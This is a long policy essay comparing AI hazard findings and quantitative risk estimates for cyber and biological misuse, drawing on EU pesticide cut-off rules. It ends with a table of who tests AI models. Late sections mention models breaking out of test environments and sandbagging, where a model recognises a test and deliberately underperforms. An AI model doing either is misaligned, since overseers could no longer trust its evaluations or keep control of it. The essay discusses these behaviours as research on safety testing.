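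The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A cyberattack in which a hacker directs the model at every step might therefore fall outside the definition, however much damage it causes.

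This definition specifies how severe the harm must be but gives no numerical probability, only the phrase "foreseeable and material," which could mean many things. California requires companies to make a hazard finding, based on thresholds they choose, and to do some assessment of risk, but not to calculate expected harm. Its damage threshold is far lower than OpenAI's. An autonomous cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property would be catastrophic under the law but well short of severe harm in OpenAI's framework. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic" only for even worse outcomes, such as threats to humanity's existence, and the company addresses the legal definition in a separate document.

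New York's legislature passed a stricter law, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A capability score alone could not have shown whether a risk was unreasonable, because that also depends on how likely the harm is. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that it would be amended to resemble California's law more closely, and the amendments removed the ban. From January 1, 2027, New York will also require companies to determine whether a model's hazard meets their own thresholds and to assess risk, but the law does not specify how probable a catastrophe must be before a company has to withhold a model.

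## Turning a test score into an estimate of harm

The EU's code calls for companies to estimate the probability and severity of a harm, but a test score provides neither. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) set out a calculation that turns a test score into such an estimate. To compare OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds, they converted both into expected harm per year.

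### Attempts, success and damage

Anterola and colleagues divide misuse into pathways, such as phishing or ransomware attacks on large companies. For each pathway they multiply three numbers:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They calculate this for a world without AI and for a world in which attackers have the model, then subtract the first result from the second. The sum of these differences over all pathways is the harm the model adds. A capability test mainly provides evidence about the probability of success.

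Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of fraud 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the success rate to 3% and changes nothing else, the expected harm rises to $30 million, so the model adds $10 million a year.

That figure applies when the public can use the model through the developer's servers. For other release conditions, Anterola and colleagues multiply it by a release factor, which is 1 for public access, lower for restricted access, and higher for open weights. In the example, a factor of 0.1 reduces the added harm to $1 million, and a factor of 3 increases it to $30 million.

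The factor should multiply the added harm, not the total. Restricting a model limits how much it helps criminals, but they can still commit the fraud they would have committed without it. Multiplying the total of $30 million by 0.1 would give $3 million, and subtracting the $20 million baseline would give an added harm of minus $17 million, as if offering the model only to a few trusted partners prevented most existing fraud. One equation in the paper does apply the factor to total harm, but the results correctly apply it to the added harm.

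### The estimate for Mythos Preview

Anterola and colleagues worked through the calculation for hacking, using Claude Mythos Preview as their example. They started from an outside estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. That estimate combines surveys of British businesses and American individuals with data on security spending. Anterola and colleagues treat the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound.

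They split the $500 billion among ten pathways, from mass phishing to attacks on national infrastructure. For ransomware against large companies, they assume that without AI there are 50,000 attempts a year, that half succeed, and that each successful attack costs $4 million. They then assume that the model leads to 10% more attempts and that 60% of the extra attempts succeed, which adds $12 billion a year (5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million). The 60% is the success rate of the newer version of Mythos Preview on AISI's cyber range The Last Ones.

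The table shows the added harm from all ten pathways. Some release factors vary with the type of attacker. Anterola and colleagues assume, for example, that identity checks keep out almost all low-skilled criminals but a smaller share of state hackers, who can pose as legitimate customers.

| Release condition | Release factor | Added harm a year | Added harm if the baseline is $100 billion or $1 trillion |
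|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion or $271.6 billion |
| Public access | 1 | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion or $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion or $78.7 billion |
| Trusted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion or $0.63 billion |
| Inside the company only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

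Anterola and colleagues warn that these figures illustrate the method and that nobody should base a release decision on them without independent validation. They call the release factors "uncited author priors", because they had no measurements of how often identity checks, filters and monitoring fail. They also chose the numbers for the ten pathways so that the total would be $500 billion.

They make only one strong claim, that public access would add more than $1 billion of harm a year whichever baseline in the interval is right. They take the $1 billion threshold from California's law as a rough yardstick, although most of their total comes from small crimes rather than single incidents of that size. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to bring the added harm below $1 billion a year. Auditors could test whether a company's access controls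 achieve that reduction.

The claim about public access is not very specific to Mythos Preview, because the model's test score has only a modest effect on the total. The score affects two of the ten pathways, which together contribute $18 billion. By the paper's figures, a model that never completed the range would still add $49.9 billion, nearly all of it through phishing, simple malware, email fraud and ransomware against smaller businesses. By the same figures, a model that completed the range every time would add $79.9 billion. Since $1 billion is 0.2% of the assumed baseline, almost any widely available model that helps criminals write convincing emails would add more than that.

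The 60% success rate is also doubtful for real attacks, because nobody was defending AISI's simulated network. Anterola and colleagues made a second estimate by multiplying the success rates for each phase of such an attack, and got 8.4%. They call the sevenfold gap an open question and keep the higher rate. With the lower rate, the total for public access would be about $52 billion.

The estimate could also be too low because it assumes that AI brings new attempts but does not help attackers who were already active. If the 50,000 existing ransomware attempts on large companies succeeded 60% of the time instead of 50%, that alone would add $20 billion. But the estimate ignores defenders who use AI, which could make it too high. If they prevented half of the added harm from the less sophisticated crimes, the total would fall from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion.

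Given these uncertainties, Anterola and colleagues base their proposed threshold on test performance rather than on the dollar figures. They would require stronger safeguards once a model completes AISI's range within a fixed computing budget, which no model had done before 2026. To prevent one lucky run from meeting the threshold, they require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success in ten attempts is enough to meet that condition.

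### From benchmark tasks to probabilities

Anterola and colleagues took one success rate straight from a test and chose most of the other inputs themselves. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a more systematic way to get the inputs, which Anterola's team adapted. Their method, developed at the research group SaferAI, has six steps:

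1. Choose a set of scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
2. Break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the steps that must succeed, and the damage from a successful attack.
3. Estimate each of these numbers without AI, using incident reports and historical rates.
4. Find a benchmark with tasks that resemble what the attackers would need the model to do.
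5. Ask experts how each number would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers in a computer simulation to get a range for annual harm.

The fifth step turns scores into probabilities. Researchers rank the benchmark's tasks by difficulty and pick about five. For each one, they ask experts to imagine a model that reliably solves that task and every easier one but usually fails at harder ones. An expert might then estimate the probability that a criminal group with this model would develop a certain kind of malware. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the true value lies between them. The experts discuss their answers as a group and then revise them individually. Researchers can then draw a curve through the results to estimate the probability for a model whose score falls between two of the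 chosen tasks.

The simulation repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for each input from that expert's ranges and calculates the harm. Over many rounds, this produces a spread of possible losses. Murray and colleagues prefer numbers to words such as "significantly" because a number is easier to prove wrong.

To get the probability that a whole attack succeeds, the researchers multiply the probabilities of its steps. This works only if each probability assumes that the attacker has already completed the earlier steps. Suppose an attack has five steps. Half of the attackers are skilled and succeed at each step 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. The average success rate at a single step is 50%, and multiplying that across five steps gives an overall success rate of about 3%. The true rate is about 30%, because most attackers who complete the first step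 are skilled and will probably complete the rest. Murray and colleagues tell experts to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded, but if experts forgot to do so, the estimate could be too low by a factor of nine, as in this example.

AI models create a similar link between steps, since a model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it. Most current risk models assume their inputs are independent, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Dropping that assumption takes a lot of work, because the number of pairs that might be linked rises from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. Murray's team also leaves out the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of attackers, although more people will probably try an attack that is more likely to work.

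### Nine models of cybercrime

SaferAI's researchers and outside specialists then applied the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*). They used two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities that a model has to detect, exploit or patch.

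In seven of the nine scenarios, they estimated that the best AI models of 2025 increased expected losses, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. They expected a further rise once models could solve all the tasks in both benchmarks. In some scenarios AI mainly brought in more attackers, and in others it mainly raised the success rate of attacks or the damage they caused. A capability test that informs only the estimate of the success rate would therefore miss much of AI's effect on expected losses.

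The estimated losses fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. This may have more to do with the method than with AI. Human experts had assessed only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses. For the rest, the researchers prompted an AI model to answer as five cybersecurity experts. Its responses included arguments that current AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. Its estimates also often covered a much narrower range than the baseline, which lowered the average by leaving out rare but very costly attacks.

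In the one scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, the result depended on which group answered. Nine human experts were each asked for 50 estimates. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Such gaps grow when researchers multiply the inputs. If three quantities were each 70% too low, their product would be less than 3% of the correct value. The human estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated one.

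The human experts made mistakes too. One expert's estimate with AI was only a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however difficult. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions, but think comparisons between scenarios can help defenders set priorities. Those comparisons also need caution, since eight of the nine scenarios rely on simulated experts.

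All nine scenarios assume that attackers can use all of the model's capabilities, so the results estimate harm without effective safeguards. Murray's team suggests that later versions could account for safeguards by multiplying the estimated harm by the probability that an attacker gets past them. Jailbreak tests such as Gray Swan's could help estimate that probability.

The defenders in these scenarios do not react to AI either. Murray and colleagues justify this by arguing that attackers will probably adopt AI faster. But companies that suffer more attacks are likely to improve their security, and the attackers will then change their methods. Jackson and colleagues describe another approach, in which researchers include defences in a network of causes and effects. The standard form of such a network cannot represent a loop in which each side keeps responding to the other. Researchers could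 instead keep the model simple and update it often, but participants in the workshop doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

Benchmarks also go out of date. Murray's team put the best score on Cybench at 55% in late 2025. By July 2026, Anterola and colleagues had ruled out Cybench as an indicator because the top score had reached about 93%, too close to the maximum to show how much better the next model is.

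### Why there is no biological figure

Anterola and colleagues began the same calculation for biological weapons but decided not to produce a number. Cybercrime is common enough that researchers can compare their assumptions with records of breaches and losses, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that Anterola and colleagues treat their base rate as effectively zero. Nobody has observed how often a complete attempt succeeds, and any casualty figure is hypothetical. Experts could guess all three numbers in the formula, but they would have no data to correct a bad guess.

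Anterola and colleagues also found no suitable biological test. They looked for one that leading models had not yet mastered, that other researchers had validated, and that covered the whole path from planning to attack. They think AISI's cyber range comes close to being such a test for cyberattacks. In biology, the virology test covers only part of the path. Anthropic's trials with human experts cover more of it, but outsiders cannot repeat them.

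They also explain why a model that scores high on a biology test might add little risk. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Language models help most with the stages that depend on information, while the stages that require materials or practical skill remain hard. They conclude that even large gains in information may not make an attack much more likely to succeed.

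This is true of the absolute probability but not of the ratio. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through the stages that depend on information and a 1% chance of getting through the practical ones, or 0.5% overall. A model that guaranteed success in the information stages would raise the overall chance to 1%. That is still low, but it has doubled, and so has the expected harm. This might matter a great deal for an attack that could kill a very large number of people.

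The practical stages may also be easier than they look. If there are three independent ways to get through a stage and each works 10% of the time, an attacker who tries all three has a 27% chance of getting through. Anterola and colleagues add that laboratory automation and AI tools for biological design are weakening these barriers. They sketch a possible threshold, such as a doubling of the overall chance of success that is due mainly to better odds at the practical stages. Applying it would require expert estimates for each stage, which nobody has yet published in a form that companies could share.

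### Expert forecasts of epidemic risk

Experts can also skip the stages and estimate the annual risk directly. In a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, but it rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on SecureBio's virology test. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models closed and guarded them against jailbreaks, and if suppliers of synthetic DNA had to screen orders and customers.

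Taken at face value, these answers imply that AI would add at least 1,200 expected deaths a year (1.2% of 100,000) without the protections and at least 100 with them. The answers cover the two protections only in combination, so they do not show how much AI companies could achieve if DNA suppliers did nothing.

It is hard to know how far to trust such forecasts. Most of the specialists did not expect models to match the virologists before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 did so within months of the survey. There is no comparable evidence on whether their risk estimates were more accurate than their forecasts of AI progress. The higher risk they forecast may also not come entirely from the ability that the test measures. A forecaster who imagines a model that good at virology may also imagine better laboratory robots and more people who know how to use AI, both of which could raise the risk independently.

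### Comparing estimates with events

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods. No such record exists for AI-enabled catastrophes, which the estimates are meant to help prevent. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend partial checks, such as varying each uncertain input to see how much the result changes. If the result barely changes, the estimate does not depend heavily on that input, but every version of the estimate could still be wrong.

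Estimates of cybercrime should be easier to check, since attacks happen every day. But attackers seldom publicise their failures, victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations, and databases of software vulnerabilities typically do not record whether AI was involved. Even an extra $67.9 billion a year could go unnoticed when estimates of the total range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Researchers would have a better chance of detecting such an increase if they repeated the same survey every year.

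Murray's team proposes narrower predictions that are easier to test. One of its risk models implies that ransomware groups will each carry out many more attacks that combine encryption with data theft once AI can solve all of BountyBench. The team thinks security companies would notice an increase of that size. It also hopes to publish predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps attackers, and then compare those predictions with the results.

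The team has already tested whether expert review catches errors in its estimates for a world without AI. The researchers secretly replaced three of 12 probabilities with false ones, and the expert who reviewed the set objected to all three. This is mildly reassuring, but the test involved one expert and does not show that the other nine probabilities were correct.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends using broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of precise probabilities where data on past failures are missing. Broad bands suit a formula in which errors multiply. If the highest plausible values for attempts, success and damage are each ten times the lowest, the highest estimate of harm is 1,000 times the lowest. A company can still act on a band this wide if all of it lies above or below the risk threshold. If the threshold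 falls inside the band, the company cannot tell from the estimate whether the risk is acceptable.

The estimate may still help a company choose between safeguards. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing their results. Two models might give very different estimates of annual losses but both predict that stricter identity checks would prevent more harm than better filters. The company would then have a good reason to start with identity checks, unless both models relied on the same wrong assumption about how often criminals get past them.

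## Whether hazard alone can justify action

Researchers cannot yet reliably estimate the harm from AI misuse. A government that insists on a reliable risk estimate before it restricts a model may still be waiting when the harm occurs. But if it restricts every model with a worrying test result, it will keep useful tools from people who defend networks or study diseases. EU pesticide regulators face a similar dilemma, and for the most dangerous substances the law bases the decision mainly on hazard.

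### The EU's cut-off criteria for pesticides

The EU's *Regulation (EC) No 1107/2009* (2009) sets the conditions for approving the active substance in a pesticide. For most substances, regulators assess risk by setting an acceptable dose with a safety margin of at least 100 and considering exposure under realistic conditions of use. But a few properties disqualify a substance with little or no regard to exposure. The table lists these "cut-off criteria" as the EU adopted them in 2009. A bioaccumulative substance is one that builds up in living things.

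| Property of the substance | Exception if exposure is negligible? |
|---|---|
| Known or presumed to cause heritable mutations | No |
| Known or presumed to cause cancer in humans | Yes |
| Known or presumed to harm human reproduction | Yes |
| Disrupts hormones in humans or wildlife | Yes |
| Persistent organic pollutant | No |
| Persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic | No |
| Very persistent and very bioaccumulative | No |

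Human exposure counts as negligible only if residues in food stay within a default limit and people have no contact with the product, for example because it stays in a closed system. A weedkiller sprayed on open fields could hardly qualify. If ECHA had classified glyphosate as a presumed carcinogen, the EU would normally have had to refuse approval, even though its assessors estimated that people eat very little of it.

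The last criterion goes further, because it requires no evidence that a substance is toxic. It covers, for example, a substance that has a half-life of more than 180 days in soil and builds up in aquatic animals to more than 5,000 times its concentration in the water. The likely reason is that regulators could not remove such a substance from the soil and the animals if they later found it to be toxic.

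The criteria still require evidence, since they exclude known and presumed carcinogens but not suspected ones. But gaps in the evidence usually count against the manufacturer, because it must normally submit complete data before the EU will approve a substance. None of the AI laws in the EU, California or New York requires a developer to get a model approved before release.

Both sides of the pesticide debate restated their case in 2026, while the European Parliament considered a reform called Omnibus X. The campaign group Pesticide Action Network (PAN) Europe defends strict rules by citing the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a serious threat before scientists know how likely the harm is. PAN Europe's *‘Food and feed safety omnibus’ threatens EU pesticide rules* calls the reform incompatible with that principle. The group also warned the European Commission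 that if regulators needed very strong evidence to reopen an approval, harm could occur before they acted.

At a parliamentary hearing on September 2, speakers argued that farmers need continued access to hazardous pesticides to maintain yields and control resistant pests. PAN Europe replies in *Parliamentary hearing on Food & Feed Safety Omnibus* (2026) that heavy spraying causes this resistance. Researchers who oppose the reform complained that most of the speakers had ties to agribusiness, according to Økologisk Nu's *573 researchers and experts warn* (2026).

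The best argument against the cut-offs, stronger than resistance, is that they can make people less safe. Suppose a fungicide is a presumed carcinogen but, at the doses farmers receive, would cause one case of cancer in a century. Its replacement does not cause cancer but poisons ten farm workers a year. The cut-off would remove the safer product. For some worrying substances that pass the cut-offs, the regulation avoids this mistake by having authorities compare alternatives. They may replace a product only if the alternative is significantly less risky and works about as well.

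The cut-offs allow only a narrow exception. If a serious danger to crops cannot be controlled in any other way, the EU may approve some of the excluded substances for up to five years, with measures to minimise exposure. PAN Europe reports that the EU has never done so, because nobody has proved that a substance was essential. Member states seem content with putting hazard first. On September 30 they agreed on a negotiating position that includes "technical zero" limits on residues of hazardous pesticides, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to tighten pesticide rules while easing burden on producers* (2026).

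### Releases that nobody can recall

Open model weights resemble a very persistent chemical, since the developer cannot retrieve the copies. The inability to reverse a release favours caution. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, that the risks spread "internationally and irreversibly" once a developer publishes the weights.

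Suppose a company can publish a model's weights today or test the model for three months first. The delay would cost users $100 million in lost benefits. There is a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, in which case publishing it would cause $10 billion of damage. The tests would certainly reveal the danger. Publishing today has an expected cost of $500 million (5% of $10 billion), so the company should wait, even though the model is probably harmless. If the company instead kept the model on its own servers and could withdraw it after 2% of the damage had occurred, the expected cost of releasing it today would be $10 million, and waiting would no longer be worthwhile.

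With open weights, waiting is worthwhile if the chance is above 1% ($100 million ÷ $10 billion), so the company does not need to know that it is 5%. A hazard finding can therefore be enough to justify action when the possible loss is so much larger than the cost of delay that even a sceptic's guess at the chance is above the break-even point. This is still a judgement about risk, but a much easier one than estimating how many attacks will happen.

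The argument fails if the possible loss has no upper limit. Feakins and colleagues point out that if a release has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity appears infinite. Any nonzero probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so this reasoning would rule out every release. It would also rule out every restriction that had a tiny chance of leading to the same catastrophe, perhaps by leaving defenders without a tool they needed.

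British safety regulation avoids this problem by requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. Safety engineers also try to eliminate a hazard before they try to reduce its risk. For an AI model, the nearest equivalent is to filter dangerous material out of the training data. Bengio and colleagues say this safeguard is currently the hardest to remove after release. Feakins and colleagues doubt that developers can filter out all of this material, because the data sets are so large.

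### The case for strengthening defences instead

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose restricting models on the basis of what those models might enable. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, sets out this view and compares AI to electricity and the internet. They restated their argument about misuse in May 2026 in the institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*.

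One argument against acting on hazard alone is that a capability is not enough to cause harm, and whether it does depends on context the model often lacks. For example, a request for a persuasive email does not show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. On this view, the best defences act after the model has produced its output, such as email filters and secure browsers. An attacker who wants a biological weapon still needs materials, equipment and practical know-how, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI.

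Defences also improve in response to new threats. Automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale that no human could match. These tools have been freely available, and defenders have been able to use them well because they know their own systems best. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that such transitions can be painful. When computer worms were new, teenagers could bring down major shopping sites. Today, schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

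Restrictions have drawbacks too. If developers train models not to look for software bugs, defenders lose a tool while determined attackers build their own. If only a few companies may hold powerful models, outside researchers cannot study them closely, and a flaw in one model can affect every product that relies on it. Narayanan and Kapoor also recall that the US government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. The government later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

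Narayanan and Kapoor think that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no sound basis, because there are no comparable past events or precise models to derive them from, and forecasters' numbers often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a fair objection to the calculation about open weights above, which depends on a damage figure that nobody could check. They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, than have governments wait for a better risk estimate.

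Their argument is stronger for hacking than for biology. The NCSC found that good security practice can prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. But defenders need time to fix each vulnerability and install the fix, and Bengio and colleagues report that new models abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. Defending against a new virus takes even longer, because a vaccine takes months to develop and produce at best.

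The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access may help in the short run, and that tests before release could give defenders time to prepare. They estimate that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail by 3 to 12 months, and they have made resilience a main research priority because efforts to prevent harm have proved insufficient.

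Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also favour a broad set of defences and say that slowing change "can buy valuable time". Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, adds that the normal-technology view holds unless there is a sharp break, such as AI systems that improve themselves. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how broad a restriction should be and how long it should last.

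### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

The cut-off criteria work because a pesticide's properties stay the same. Glyphosate is the same molecule in every field, although the surfactants in a product like Roundup can make the mixture more harmful. Tools can also make an AI model more harmful, but their effect can be far larger, and people keep inventing better ones after the model's release.

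*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of software flaws called buffer overflows. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. The model would have fallen below a 50% threshold in the first test and exceeded it in the second.

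Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can establish a lower limit on a model's abilities but never an upper one. GPT-4 Turbo is now obsolete, and they thought later models might depend less on such software. The problem remains, though, because Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached AISI's compute limit. A negative result is reassuring about misuse only if evaluators are better than attackers at bringing out the model's abilities. Evaluators can gain that advantage by testing versions without safeguards, but they lose it if attackers steal or download the weights.

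Readers who take a success rate on AISI's undefended ranges as the chance of breaking into a real company probably make the opposite mistake and overstate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar gap in medicine. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

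These errors may partly cancel out, but nobody can assume they will. Suppose better tools would raise a model's success rate fourteenfold, as they did for GPT-4 Turbo, and active defenders would cut it to a fifth. The real rate would then be almost three times the measured one. If better tools only doubled the rate, the real rate would be less than half the measured one.

Exposure works differently too, because attackers choose their targets. Suppose 5% of networks are weak and a model can break into them 30% of the time, but it succeeds only 0.1% of the time against the rest. An attack on a random network has a 1.6% chance of success. An attacker who looks for weak networks first has a 30% chance, almost 19 times as high. Average exposure is useful for assessing pesticide residues in bread, but it can be badly misleading about misuse. People avoid a product with a cancer label, but a developer's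 public warning that its model is dangerous may backfire by attracting criminals.

Toxicologists also have data on dose and response, and records of who fell ill. AI researchers have little of either, and Narayanan and Kapoor complain of a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers actually use AI. Long studies like those that tracked American pesticide users for years would be of limited use, because developers replace their models within months and the evidence about a particular model could arrive after everyone has stopped using it.

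### Models that create their own exposure

The separation between hazard and exposure is least useful when the model itself takes harmful actions that nobody requested. For misuse, the number of attempts depends on people. For a model acting on its own, it depends on how often people run the model and on its propensity:

expected harmful acts = number of runs × probability that the model tries × probability that it succeeds

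If people run a model ten million times a day and it attempts something harmful once in a million runs, it will make ten harmful attempts a day even if no user is malicious. The last two terms are properties of the model, so propensity belongs partly with the hazard and partly with exposure. The model can also have some influence over the number of runs if it can break out of a test environment, as OpenAI's models did in 2026, and use other people's computers. A pathogen is a better comparison than a pesticide, because it too can spread beyond the place where someone first released it.

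Propensity can also distort the measurement of capability. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model might recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Further training can sometimes bring out the hidden ability, but only if the trainers have examples of the task, and they would have none for a kind of attack that no human has discovered. Evaluators can give a model what looks like a chance to do harm unobserved, but this can only reveal bad behaviour, not prove that the model is safe. Bengio and colleagues report that such difficulties have become a major challenge for safety testing in practice.

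Barnett and Thiergart point out that a company could lose control of a model while training it or using it internally. Delaying a public release is therefore not enough to address this danger, and a worrying result should also lead the company to limit what the model can reach on the company's systems.

### When a hazard finding is enough, and for how long

These arguments support acting on a hazard finding alone, for a limited time, when four conditions hold:

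- The model has shown an ability that could cause severe harm by a plausible route, or good tests have failed to rule it out.
- The harm would be very hard to reverse, either because the developer could not withdraw the model or because the damage would be done before anyone noticed.
- Better evidence about exposure is unlikely to arrive before the harm does.
- The delay costs little compared with the possible loss, and defenders and safety researchers can still use the model.

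Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview in April 2026 fits these conditions fairly well. Anthropic could have withdrawn the model from its servers, but it could not have taken back knowledge of a software flaw that an attacker had already found with it. Anthropic's partners could still use the model for defence. An indefinite ban would have been much harder to justify once open models had similar capabilities.

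If a developer can monitor a model and withdraw it quickly, a gradual release is often better than a ban, because the developer can learn how people try to misuse the model while few have access. A developer that releases a model's weights openly can't limit access first in this way, so the case for testing before release is stronger.

Every temporary restriction needs a review date and a list of developments that would end it early. For example, defenders might fix the weaknesses the model can exploit, or a stronger test might show that the plausible route to harm does not work. A restriction also loses much of its purpose once attackers can get an equally capable model elsewhere. If a credible risk estimate becomes available, it should replace the hazard finding as the basis for the decision, even if that means keeping the restriction.

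The dispute over Omnibus X is partly about whether such review dates are worth the effort. EU pesticide approvals normally expire, and the Commission wants to make many of them indefinite so that regulators can focus on the riskiest substances. It hopes to cut administrative costs by about 25% to 35%, according to Ecotox Blog's *European Commission proposes indefinite approval of pesticide active substances* (2026). PAN Europe says that 49 substances, including glyphosate, would automatically receive indefinite approval if the proposal took effect unchanged. According to Økologisk Nu, the researchers who asked Parliament to pause the reform say that a modest increase in EFSA's resources could significantly speed up its overdue reviews.

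If a review misses its deadline, a pesticide whose approval expires has to leave the market, but an AI model whose restriction expires can be released. Automatic expiry is reasonable for a model that stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can still withdraw the model. For open weights, the restriction should end only when the review is complete, and the review should have a firm deadline so that delay does not turn into a permanent ban.

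## Who should test capability, estimate exposure and decide

When an AI model is temporarily restricted, someone has to test the model, someone has to find out how attackers use similar ones, and someone has to decide when to lift the restriction. The company that sells the model often does most of this work. Governments have regulated chemicals for much longer than AI and have divided the same jobs in several ways.

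### How chemical agencies divide the work

IARC is the furthest from decisions. It judges hazards but approves no products, so it has no earlier approvals to defend. It also cannot demand data, which put its glyphosate panel at a disadvantage.

The EU divides pesticide regulation among three bodies. ECHA classifies hazards, EFSA assesses risk, and the European Commission decides on approval together with the member states. The roles can overlap, as when EFSA and ECHA both judged whether glyphosate is a cancer hazard. Overlap provides a second opinion but makes it harder for outsiders to tell whose verdict counts.

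In the United States, EPA judges a pesticide's hazard, estimates the risk and approves the label. It can demand studies from manufacturers and go straight from assessment to decision. But its critics can always suspect that it adjusted the science to suit the decision. Courts can check the agency, but one took two years to throw out its 2020 decision on glyphosate.

### Why the Red Book advised against separate organisations

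Congress asked for advice on this question when it commissioned the Red Book. The American Industrial Health Council, a business group, and supporters of a House bill, H.R. 638, wanted to move risk assessment out of the regulatory agencies. The National Research Council rejected the idea. Its committee examined four agencies, including EPA and the Food and Drug Administration, and found "no clear advantage of one administrative structure over another".

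The National Academies, the council's parent organisation, published the committee's reasons in full. The committee argued that assessors and regulators need to talk to each other, because an assessor who estimates future exposure has to know which restrictions the regulator is considering, and the regulator has to know how uncertain the estimate is. A separate organisation might also deliver its reports too late to be useful. The committee found no clear evidence that keeping the two staffs apart protected assessments from political influence. It thought the main problem was a lack of data, which no reorganisation would supply.

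The committee did want a clear conceptual distinction between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. If people merely suspect that economic or political concerns influenced an assessment, both the assessment and the decision lose credibility. The committee recommended several procedures to prevent this:

- An agency should write a detailed risk assessment, open to the public, before it decides whether to regulate. It should also write one when it declines to act on a seriously disputed risk.
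- Independent scientists should review the assessment before the agency announces a plan, because agencies are less receptive to criticism afterwards. The agency may overrule the reviewers but should respond to their criticisms in public.
- In an emergency, the agency may act first and submit its assessment for review promptly afterwards.
- If several agencies are likely to regulate the same substance soon, their scientists should assess it jointly. Each agency can then make a different decision based on the same assessment.

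EPA adopted the Red Book's principles, according to an archived EPA history. D. Warner North, who had served on the Red Book committee, repeated in the National Research Council's *Issues in Risk Assessment* (1993) that the solution was a better process, not new institutions.

This advice applies only partly to AI because the committee studied public agencies that did not sell the chemicals they assessed. It opposed moving assessments from one public body to another, and that objection does not support leaving them to the manufacturer. Its proposed rules would also bar people from reviewing a substance in which their employer had a substantial financial interest. Under similar rules, OpenAI's staff could not serve as independent reviewers of a risk assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra.

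### Who does these jobs for AI

The table shows how the work was divided in late 2026, and what evidence each body has about exposure.

| Body | Main job | Evidence about exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Test their models, add safeguards, decide on release | Usage logs, blocked requests, closed accounts |
| UK AISI | Tests capability and safeguards | Little, apart from incidents in its own tests |
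| US CAISI | Tests American and foreign models | Little of its own |
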